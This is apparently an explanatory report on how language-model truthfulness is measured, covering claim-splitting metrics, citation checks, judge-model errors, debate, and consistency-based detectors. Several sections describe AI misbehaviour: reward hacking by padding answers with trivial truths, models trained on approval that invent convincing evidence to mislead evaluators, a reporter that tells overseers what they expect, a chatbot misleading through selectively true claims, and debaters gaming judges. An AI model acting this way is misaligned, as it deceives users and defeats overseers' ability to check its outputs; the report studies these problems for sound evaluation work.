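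*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared SAFE with human raters on answers that cited research papers. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten answers, which took about ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. SAFE agreed with their consensus 94.0% of the time on whether the cited source was real and correctly described, but only 81.8% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the verdicts about support. SAFE's lower agreement on support is consistent with its reliance on extracts, though ten answers from one field are a small sample.

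### Combining the verdicts

Let *T* be the number of claims checked in an answer and *S* the number that the evidence supports. *Precision* is the supported share:

*P* = *S* / *T*.

A model's FActScore is its average precision over the prompts it answers. Based on human labels, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, 71.5%. The score leaves out prompts that a model declines, and ChatGPT declined 14% of all prompts, so Min and colleagues recommend also reporting the share of abstentions and the average number of claims.

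Precision alone favours a model that says very little. Later metrics therefore add *recall*, which depends on *K*, the number of facts a reader wants:

*R*ₖ = min(1, *S* / *K*).

F1@*K* is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1@*K* = 2*PR*ₖ / (*P* + *R*ₖ),

or zero if the evidence supports no claims. The harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low, so a model can't make up for a nearly empty answer with perfect precision.

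Suppose a model writes a biography with 20 claims and the evidence supports 16 of them, for a precision of 80%. The model then adds 20 trivial truths, such as that England is a country. The evidence now supports 36 of 40 claims, so precision rises to 90%, although the four unsupported claims remain and the reader has learned nothing more about the subject.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@20 | F1@40 |
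|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cautious sentence | 2 | 2 | 100% | 18% | 10% |
| Original biography | 20 | 16 | 80% | 80% | 53% |
| Padded biography | 40 | 36 | 90% | 95% | 90% |

F1@*K* penalizes an answer that offers only a cautious sentence, but not one padded with trivial truths. Recall counts supported claims whether or not the reader wanted them, so padding raises both precision and recall.

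*K* is also hard to choose, because readers rarely say how many facts they want. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) follows VeriScore in setting *K* to the median number of supported claims across all the models' answers in the same field. A model's score then depends on which other models the researchers tested. Amatya and colleagues found that comparing against a different group of models changed F1@*K* by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

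### Training a model against the score

Padding matters more when developers use such a score as a reward in training. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent replication of five methods for making models more factual. They rebuilt each method as its creators had described it, applied all five to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and compared the results on the same questions.

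No method fully matched its published results. On the common test, none substantially improved on the untrained model. The two statistically significant gains were a 0.017 rise in one method's F1@*K* on biographies, after irrelevant claims were removed, and a rise in precision for a method called FAITH.

FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, at 37%, because its answers were so short. The model had been trained on short question-and-answer data, and when asked for a biography it tended to reply with a word or a single sentence. Its answers contained 0.4 supported claims on average, compared with 12 without this training, and its recall was only 2%. On general instructions, many of its replies contained no claims. Its precision there is 10% if those replies count as zero and 78% if they are excluded.

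FactGRPO, another of the five methods, has a reward that favours padding. Its main term is

*S* / (1 + *T*),

which is nearly the same as precision. In the example above, the padding would raise it from 16/21, or 0.76, to 36/41, or 0.88. The full reward also includes a language model's rating of how relevant the answer is, but this counted for too little to change the result. With or without the rating, the reward rose with the number of claims that were supported but irrelevant.

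It is less clear whether the model learned to exploit this weakness in the reward. Amatya and colleagues report that 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims, and they describe this as reward hacking. But the figure ranged from 36% to 46% across all the methods that answered at length, which puts FactGRPO at the bottom of the range. On general instructions, a quarter of FactGRPO's supported claims were irrelevant, compared with a fifth of the untrained model's. The replication used only a tenth of the published amount of training, and more training might have made the problem worse.

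One possible fix is to remove irrelevant claims, which lowered precision by 4–7 percentage points on biographies and 11–15 on general instructions for the methods that answered at length. These drops are probably overestimates, because when two human checkers agreed, they endorsed only 55% of the filter's decisions to remove a claim. Song and colleagues argue that SAFE's relevance step also removes many claims worth checking. Judging from the published percentages, FActScore's human labeling kept irrelevant claims in the total and counted them against the model, but its automatic version checks only whether Wikipedia supports a claim.

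The replication shows how fragile the measurements are, because the choice of evidence, of *K* and of the judging model each changed the scores more than any of the five training methods did. It tested one small model with limited training, so it doesn't show that factuality training can't work.

### Unsupported claims and obscure subjects

A claim is unsupported if the checker did not find evidence for it, so it may be false, or it may be true but missing from the source. Min and colleagues define their score relative to a source that readers trust, because sources can conflict. They assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these roughly meet the assumptions.

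Even so, the label covers quite different problems. The researchers examined 30 of Perplexity AI's unsupported claims:

| What was wrong | Claims |
|---|---|
| A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim | 13 |
| Wikipedia did not mention something it should have, if true | 7 |
| The claim was subjective | 5 |
| The human label was wrong | 3 |
| The claim was irrelevant | 1 |
| Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong | 1 |

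One of the seven was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Her page did not mention the film and the film's page did not mention her, so the raters inferred that the claim was wrong. That inference is reasonable for a notable role, but an omission is weaker evidence than a contradiction. In another case, a rater rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Arbore's page did not mention it, but the newspaper's did.

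Amatya and colleagues measured how much the source matters by checking the same biographies against web search and against the subject's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia, precision was about 20 points lower for the methods that gave long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand. On the claims where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If these rates held for every claim, the untrained model's measured precision of 35% on biographies would correspond to a true precision of about 57%.

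The error is probably largest for obscure subjects. Suppose that 90% of what a model writes is true, both about a head of state and about a village poet. The source covers 95% of the true claims about the head of state and 40% of those about the poet, and it supports none of the false ones. If the score is the share of claims the source supports, the model will score 86% on the head of state and 36% on the poet. An examiner might conclude that the model invents most of what it writes about poets.

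Gaps in Wikipedia may partly explain why ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the rarest. Min and colleagues connect the drop with how often the people appear in training data, and models do learn less about obscure subjects. But rarer people also tend to have shorter Wikipedia articles, and the score doesn't separate the two effects. Perplexity AI's score fell by half over the same range even though it could search the web. It might have searched badly, or found true information that Wikipedia lacked.

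Other evidence suggests that the models' own errors cause much of the decline. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. In art and research, where questions about real and invented works were worded the same way, models tended to refuse to answer about invented works but give false answers about real, little-known ones. The researchers suspect that a model has usually learned a little about a real work in training, enough to attempt an answer but not enough to get it right.

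The confusion matters in practice because a developer who rewards supported claims also penalises true ones that the source doesn't cover. A model that could state such facts about the village poet correctly would get a higher reward for leaving them out.

### Opinions, predictions and lost connections

Some statements have no truth value, or do not have one yet. Perplexity AI's biography of the actor Chadwick Boseman included the judgement that his achievements would prove as heroic as those of his characters. Perplexity AI had copied this from a journalist quoted on Wikipedia. The raters marked it unsupported, although no evidence could have shown it to be true or false.

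Song and colleagues argue that FActScore and SAFE are unsuitable for most kinds of writing because they treat every claim as verifiable. VeriScore leaves opinions and advice out of the count, which is fairer but leaves part of the answer unchecked. If a financial adviser's report contains ten correct facts about a company and a reckless prediction that its shares will double, only the facts affect its score, even though the prediction could ruin the client. Human checkers also sometimes disagree with the software about what to leave out. In the hand-check by Amatya and colleagues, both checkers judged that 24 of the 300 extracted "claims" were not claims.

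A model's score on one kind of writing does not reliably predict its score on another. Song and colleagues tested 16 models on several tasks and found that scores on biographies did not necessarily correlate with scores on answers to questions.

Splitting can also remove the connection between two claims. "The minister resigned because of the scandal" contains a resignation, a scandal and a causal link. If the extractor lists only the first two, both can be marked true while a false causal link goes unchecked. Splitting can just as easily drop conditions and hedges, for example by reducing "The drug is safe if the patient has no kidney disease" to "the drug is safe", which the answer didn't claim.

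Errors can also spread from one claim to others. If a biography wrongly gives its subject a career in the navy, every later claim about ships and promotions depends on that error. Min and colleagues had raters label such dependent claims irrelevant, and these made up most of the claims with that label in InstructGPT's biographies. A model can therefore lose many points for one misunderstanding but only one point for a wrong dosage in a page of medical advice.

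### Omissions and misleading truths

The biography of Mary I also shows how an accurate answer can mislead its reader. It says that she became queen in 1553, that she was excluded from the succession after her father annulled his marriage to her mother, and that her half-brother inherited the throne. Min and colleagues give it as an example of high precision and low recall because it never explains how she got back into the line of succession. Parliament had restored her place while her father was still alive, but a reader of the biography could easily conclude that she took the throne without any legal claim.

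F1@*K* would penalize the biography only for being short. Adding two sentences about her clothes would improve its score as much as adding two about the succession. Someone has to decide beforehand what the answer should contain to detect the omission. Fan and colleagues mention the benchmark KnowMT-Bench, which checks answers against a reference answer or a list of facts they must include. But such a list is an answer key, and splitting an answer into claims was supposed to remove the need for one.

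Omissions can also be deliberate. Imagine that a company's chatbot describes a trial of the company's drug:

- Forty of the 50 patients who took the drug recovered.
- The trial took place at three hospitals.
- A medical journal published the results.

Suppose that all of this is true, but 41 of the 50 patients who took a placebo also recovered. The chatbot would score 100% on a claim-by-claim check, but most readers would form a false belief. If the chatbot believes each sentence, it also meets the narrow definition of honesty from *Truthful AI*. It fails only under a broader definition, such as the one from Askell and colleagues, which counts causing false beliefs as dishonest.

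Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score may not suit text that includes "intentional or implicit deception". They are referring to human writing, but the limitation also applies to a model with a reason to mislead. A model trained to avoid unsupported claims could still mislead by choosing which supported claims to include, and this would not change its score.

### When the model must cite its sources

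An examiner can avoid some of the difficulty of finding evidence by making the model supply it. Fan and colleagues do this in HalluHard, which has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

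The research questions come from papers published by 2023, half of them little known and half with more than 1,000 citations. The medical questions come from guidelines of similar age. The material could therefore have been in the models' training data, so its recency is unlikely to explain their errors.

For everything except programming, the checker extracts claims together with their citations and searches for the cited sources in up to five rounds. Unlike SAFE, it opens web pages and PDFs and selects the most relevant passages. It then checks whether the source exists as described and whether its content supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the statement that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The citation was correct, but according to the paper, the answers should not change over time.

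The table gives the hallucination rates that Fan and colleagues published in February 2026. The programming rates are not directly comparable with the others, because a programming answer counts as a hallucination if it contains even one invented package, import or function.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
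| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% | 52.8% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% | 91.1% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% | 92.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% | 50.3% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% | 71.8% |

Search halved the average rate for Claude Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2 Thinking. But with search, GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly worse on legal cases and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming.

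Search helped most with finding real sources. On research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of its claims, down from 73.8%. For Claude Opus 4.5, faulty references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. Fan and colleagues attribute some of the remaining failures to PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results.

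Mistakes also carried over from one turn to the next, which can't be detected with a single-question test. Outside programming, hallucination rates tended to rise in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later. In programming, hallucination rates fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

Without search, Claude Opus 4.5 had to remember both a fact and a document that states it, so the 84% in the table does not mean that 84% of what it wrote about research was false. A person can know that aspirin thins the blood without being able to name a paper that says so. The GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of only about 1% on LongFact, even without browsing. LongFact covers well-documented subjects, whereas HalluHard requires specialised detail and a source for it, so the two rates measure performance on different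 tasks.

When answers must include citations, a true claim with an invented reference counts as a hallucination, and a false claim passes if the cited source contains the same error. If the cited documents are available, the examiner can call a claim unsupported without searching the whole web, which is fairer to answers about obscure subjects. But a model can lower its hallucination rate by making only safe, general claims. Fan and colleagues check up to five randomly chosen claims from each answer, so that long and short answers count about equally, but this doesn't measure how much useful detail an answer contains.

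The presence of a citation shows very little about whether a sentence is supported. When Min and colleagues examined biographies written by Perplexity AI in 2023, they found citations on 36.0% of the supported sentences and 37.6% of the unsupported ones.

When a model can search, it is no longer purely generative, and the test measures how well it finds and reads documents more than what it remembers. The examiner can also compare the model's statement with a text the model has seen. A mismatch doesn't prove the model lied, since it may have misread the page. If the model cites a paper for a specific result but could not open it, the citation implies a check that never took place. That looks more like bluffing than an ordinary mistake, but the hallucination rate counts both the same way.

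## How far can the judge be trusted?

When an answer is free text, a judge has to decide whether it matches a reference answer, whether a web page supports it, or whether it is right. That verdict stands in for the ground truth, so the judge's mistakes become part of the score. The judge is usually another language model, because people are slow and expensive. People also make mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit some of them.

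### What the judge has to go on

Judging is easiest with a reference answer, as in SimpleQA, because the grader only has to compare two texts. A judge with retrieved evidence, such as SAFE, must work out what the evidence implies. A judge with neither relies on what it learned in training, as TruthfulQA's trained judge did. If it learned the same myth as the model it is judging, it will probably mark the myth as true.

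In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) measured how much seeing the correct answer helps a judge. Four small open models rated answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers already knew which were correct. Without the correct answer to compare against, the judges gave correct answers 3.91 on average and wrong ones 2.32. With it, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, which roughly doubled the gap.

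*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which judges based on GPT-4 were far from reliable at finding factual errors, but consistently did better when given retrieved text as evidence. It also describes a 2024 test in which researchers deliberately put errors into answers, and judge models missed the drop in quality more than half the time.

### How judge errors distort a score

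Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. The judge flags 45 of the false claims (90%) but also 95 of the 950 true ones (10%). About two thirds of the 140 flagged claims are therefore true, and the measured rate of false claims is 14% when the real rate is 5%.

Let *f* be the real share of false claims, *c* the share of false claims that the judge catches, and *a* the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. The measured share is

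*m* = *cf* + *a*(1 − *f*),

and solving for *f* gives

*f* = (*m* − *a*) / (*c* − *a*).

In the example, this is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for judge models, along with a confidence interval.

The distortion depends on how often the model errs. If 80% of a model's claims were false, the same judge would report 74%, so it makes good models look worse than they are and very bad ones look better. It also understates progress, because if a developer halved the share of false claims from 5% to 2.5%, the measured rate would fall only from 14% to 12%.

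The correction requires estimates of *c* and *a*, which come from a sample of claims that people have labelled true or false. Lee and colleagues give a case in which about 200 labelled examples narrow the interval to ten percentage points, which is still too wide when errors are rare. With 100 true and 100 false claims in the labelled sample, the estimate of 5% in the example would have a margin of about seven points either way, however many other claims the judge checked. Reducing the margin to one point would take roughly 5,000 labelled true claims, because a small error in estimating *a* greatly changes the result when nearly all the claims are true.

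The correction also works badly with a weak judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. If a judge catches 55% of false claims and flags 45% of true ones, the denominator is 0.10, so a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

The labelled sample can contain a different mix of true and false claims from the text under test, because the examiner estimates *c* only from false claims and *a* only from true ones. But the judge must make mistakes at the same rates in the sample as in the text under test, so the sample should come from the same kind of text. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews, relied on this assumption when it used 164 labelled pairs to correct a judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs.

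The assumption may fail when an examiner compares two models. A second model might make claims that are 8% false but so well written that the judge catches only 70% of the false ones and flags only 5% of the true ones. Its measured rate would be 10.2%, which looks better than the first model's 14%. If the examiner corrects that rate using the judge's error rates on the first model's text, the estimate falls to 0.25%. The correction makes the mistake worse because it counts nearly every flag as a false alarm.

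### What sways judge models

Judges' ratings depend on more than the answer being rated. Guerra and colleagues had four small models answer questions, then answer them again after being shown the views of six invented people. Six judges rated each of the second answers twice, once with those views visible and once without. The answer was the same in both ratings, so any systematic difference between them came from showing the judge the views.

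On TruthfulQA questions, one judge, Mistral-7B, gave higher ratings when all six people were right and lower ratings when all six were wrong. Four judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, did the opposite, and one judge's ratings hardly changed. Some judges may rate an answer higher when it appears next to bad ones, while others may rate each answer partly on the quality of the whole group, but the experiment doesn't test either explanation. Averaging the judges' ratings could hide their errors, which partly cancel out.

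The order of the answers can also affect which one a judge picks. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) had judges pick the better of two pieces of creative writing, then swapped the order and asked again. GPT-4o-mini contradicted its first choice 79% of the time, mostly by picking the same position both times. Kimi-K2.6 contradicted its first choice only 11% of the time.

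The LongJudgeBench benchmark has 1,944 cases with expert judgements, and its texts average more than 9,000 tokens. Across all models and prompts, judges agreed with the experts 56% of the time on average, and the best combination reached 67%. Guessing between two texts would give about 50%. Much of the benchmark concerns quality, which experts may also dispute, so these figures don't directly measure errors about truth. The most relevant part tests whether judges can tell if the final answer in a long piece of reasoning is correct. Giving them a reference answer raised average accuracy on this part from 55% to 82%.

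Accuracy fell with length on some tasks but not on others, so length alone doesn't explain the failures. In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the direction of the molecule was uncertain. The response was about 12,000 tokens long but spent only a few sentences on that difficulty. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A judge that mistakes coverage for substance will reward a model for covering other material when it can't answer the question.

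### Should the judge split the answer into claims?

Gharsallah and colleagues tested whether scores fall steadily as an answer gets worse. They took 100 questions with reference answers and made five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one with errors throughout. In an answer about US Independence Day, for example, they changed the date of the Declaration first to 5 August 1776 and then to 5 August 1781, and the last version described the colonies as having escaped Spanish rule.

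Judges that scored the whole answer against the reference had correlations with the level of damage between −0.62 and −0.74, where −1 would mean that scores fell in a perfect straight line as damage increased. Methods that split the text into claims and compared those with the reference reached −0.82 to −0.87. The test somewhat favours splitting, because the researchers spread the errors evenly across the versions, so the number of wrong claims rises in even steps. A judge that fails an answer for one wrong date won't match those steps, but it isn't necessarily mistaken. However, splitting also ranked the versions more accurately, which doesn't require even steps. The experiments date from 2025 and used small or older models.

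Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, found that it matters which text the judge splits. The judge used a reference answer to label another answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported. For questions from the ASQA dataset, half the answers were complete and half left out part of the reference. For TruthfulQA questions, half the answers were correct and half were false. The table gives the range across three judge models.

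| What the judge splits into claims | Accuracy on incomplete answers (ASQA) | Accuracy on false answers (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | 55.0–77.8% | 96.3–97.8% |
| Nothing | 69.8–85.0% | 93.0–97.0% |
| The reference | 86.8–97.5% | 95.5–98.5% |
| Both | 75.5–90.0% | 96.8–98.0% |

Each column also includes the complete or correct answers, which were easy to accept because they were exact copies of the reference. Splitting an answer produces a list of what it contains, which doesn't show the judge what is missing. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers as incomplete when it split the answer, compared with 87% when it split the reference.

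These labels are strict, because an answer could be true in every detail and still count as only partially supported. When Zhang labelled 60 of the ASQA answers by hand, using a more lenient standard, splitting the answer worked slightly better than judging it whole. An examiner therefore has to decide whether omissions count before choosing a judge. They often should count when measuring honesty, since a model can mislead by leaving things out.

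### When people are the judges

The correction for judge error treats human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues state this assumption, and also assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. A corrected score therefore estimates what people would have decided, which may be wrong.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes this worse. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. The reward imitated human ratings or, for programs, the simple tests people tend to write. The researchers then asked people to judge the outputs, giving them three minutes per story question and ten per program. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most readers far longer than three minutes.

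| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the models' outputs more after training, although the outputs were hardly more correct, if at all. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers without contradicting themselves. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people far less often.

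In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later examined the code and found serious problems. In the story task, the model that gave the reward never saw the story, so it could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The model being trained saw an extract too short to answer 86–88% of the questions. The original team replied that limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators face it too, but their paper had not mentioned this limit.

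Chandna and colleagues then reran the version that used general preferences, with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved in the original. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. Restoring the short extracts brought accuracy back to around chance. However, it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the choice of model and the other changes probably mattered too.

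The human results still show that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but they are no longer evidence that ordinary training on human approval has this effect. The models mostly had no way to find the right answer, and the reward could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training could only make the models more persuasive. This setup is very different from a normal training run, but it illustrates what may happen on questions where nobody checks the facts.

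In *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people judge a model's claims, many of the successful participants asked pointed questions until the model contradicted itself. According to the study, this would probably fail against a model that is good at deceiving, or one that is wrong but consistent.

### A model that knows more than its judge

Evaluators could have caught most of the errors in these experiments with more time and better evidence. It is harder to judge a model that knows something its evaluators could not find out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the difficulty with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan of action and forecasts what the security camera will show. People watch the forecast and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe.

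Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast looks fine, but the predictor must in some sense have represented the trick, or it could not have forecast the picture. To find out whether the diamond is still there, the developers add a reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal computations. They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer.

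Two different reporters would do well in this training. A *direct translator* puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in the room, for example, the translator looks for the diamond among those points. A *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from watching the video. In the simple cases, people are right, so both reporters give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ only when the video would fool a person, and then the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

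Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 training cases, a perfect translator's answers will differ from 20 labels, while a perfect simulator's will match all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. A test scored with labels from the same people would also favour the simulator, because the translator's 20 correct answers would count as errors.

The argument shows only that this could happen. Christiano and colleagues look for the worst case, and they say it isn't clear whether training would produce a reporter that translates what the predictor knows or one that simulates a labeller. They think it plausible that translation is the more natural solution, because the predictor has already worked out what is happening in the scene. But a language model is first trained to predict what people write, so it may already have much of what it needs to simulate a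 labeller. TruthfulQA's imitative falsehoods show that models can repeat people's false beliefs, but they don't show that those models had learned the correct answers.

One proposed remedy is to detect the simulator by what it computes. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviews entries to a competition on the problem, describes a plan to penalise reporters whose workings would help another model predict what a person will believe. This seems difficult to me because an honest reporter also needs a model of how people think about diamonds and rooms to answer in their terms. The penalty would have to distinguish modelling a person's concepts from predicting that person's mistakes.

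### Can AI help the judge?

The other main response is to give the judge more information. A second model can criticise the answer, or two models can argue for opposite answers while the judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this second method, debate, in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong.

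Early experiments favoured debate when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many human errors under consultancy arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can quote the missing passage. Debate has less to add when the judge already has all the information, and its results in that setting have been mixed.

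*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of little-known questions about science and technology, and about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate. Under consultancy it barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

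The improvement is less impressive than it sounds because the participants started below the 50% that guessing would give. The percentages imply that the debate group had about 92 people, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. Combining people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges gained less from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Using groups of AI judges did not reliably help either. When the researchers gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different starting beliefs and had them discuss a debate, an outnumbered copy gave up its answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Groups of different models showed the opposite pattern, so near-identical judges may come to agree more without becoming more accurate.

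Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a condition that may explain some of the mixed results. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second model (the critic) agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings, where the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions than when it heard only the first model. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the criticism instead of trusting it.

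In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking after receiving a critique. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings can't establish a general rule. They also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so the method needs less computation.

When a judge relies on AI help, the models providing it can also exploit that reliance. Carro and colleagues cite 2026 work in which training models to debate before a weaker judge improved their mathematics but also taught them to game the judge. They cite another 2026 study in which debate training reduced gaming compared with a standard method of training on AI feedback. Debate also does little about a mistake that both sides share, because a critic that has learned the same falsehood as the model it is checking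 will not object to it.

Elasky and colleagues suggest checking whether the critic outperforms the judge, and whether the judge verifies what it is told, before using the method. Measuring the critic's advantage requires problems with known solutions, so they chose programming and logic. An examiner would have to assume the advantage still holds on questions that no person can answer.

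## Can truthfulness be scored with no answer key at all?

Sometimes an examiner has no answer key, no source to search and no judge who knows the subject, and must score models from their answers alone. Suppose one model gives the true answer to each of 100 questions about popular myths, however often the examiner repeats or rewords them, and another gives the myth just as reliably. A score based only on how stable and coherent the answers are will be the same for both.

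### Why outputs alone cannot settle truth

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) make this argument precise in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. In their experiments, two models judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", exactly one of which is true. When both models accept the same claim and reject the other, they are either both right or both wrong, and an examiner who doesn't know which claim is true can't tell which. Collecting more unlabelled verdicts doesn't help, because every such pair has the same ambiguity. To estimate how often the models share an error of this kind, the examiner has to assume something about which claims are true or about how models make mistakes.

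Scoring truthfulness without an answer key means relying on other assumptions. A model's made-up claims may vary from one answer to the next while what it knows stays the same. True statements are consistent, so if two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. An honest answer may also help predict what other honest models will answer. Checks based on these assumptions are useful, but none reliably detects imitative falsehoods, which are popular errors that many models learn from the same human writing.

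### Asking the same question again

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) based *SelfCheckGPT* on the idea that a model's invented claims vary from one answer to the next. Their method takes one main answer, generates 20 more to the same prompt with added randomness, and checks how well each sentence of the main answer agrees with the others. They tried five ways of checking, including counting rare words and setting multiple-choice questions about the text. In the most accurate version, a language model decides whether each extra answer supports the sentence. A "no" counts as 1 and a "yes" as 0, and these are averaged, so a sentence that 15 of the 20 answers fail to support scores 0.75.

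The researchers tested the method on 238 encyclopedia-style passages by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the sentences. Whole-passage scores correlated at 0.78 with the human labels, compared with 0.58 for the best measure based on GPT-3's token probabilities. Replacing the 20 extra answers with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the correlation to 0.86, so GPT-3's own answers were a fairly good substitute for a reference text. But 32 of the passages were entirely fabricated, which made the test easier. When the researchers left those out and looked for seriously wrong sentences in the rest, the average precision was 53%, against 30% for picking sentences at random.

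Two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore measured variation in meaning:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness.
2. Put two answers in the same group if, in the context of the question, each implies the other. A language model makes this decision.
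3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

In the simplest version, which needs only the text of the answers, *p*ᶜ is the share of answers in group *c*, and the semantic entropy is

−Σ *p*ᶜ ln *p*ᶜ.

If seven answers share one meaning, two share another and one stands alone, this is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

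where the nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms.

| Ten answers to one question | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten different meanings | 2.30 |
| Groups of seven, two and one | 0.80 |
| The truth ten times | 0 |
| The same myth ten times | 0 |

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Ordinary entropy, which treats every rewording as a different answer, reached 0.69. Semantic entropy sometimes fails to group answers that agree. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

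The zero for the myth is consistent with the method's purpose. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to find *confabulations*, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, such as naming one drug target in one answer and a different one in the next. They exclude misconceptions learned in training, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic mistakes in reasoning. Semantic entropy therefore works much less well as a general truth score. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied it to TruthfulQA's questions about common myths and reports an average entropy of 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, with an AUROC of only 0.58.

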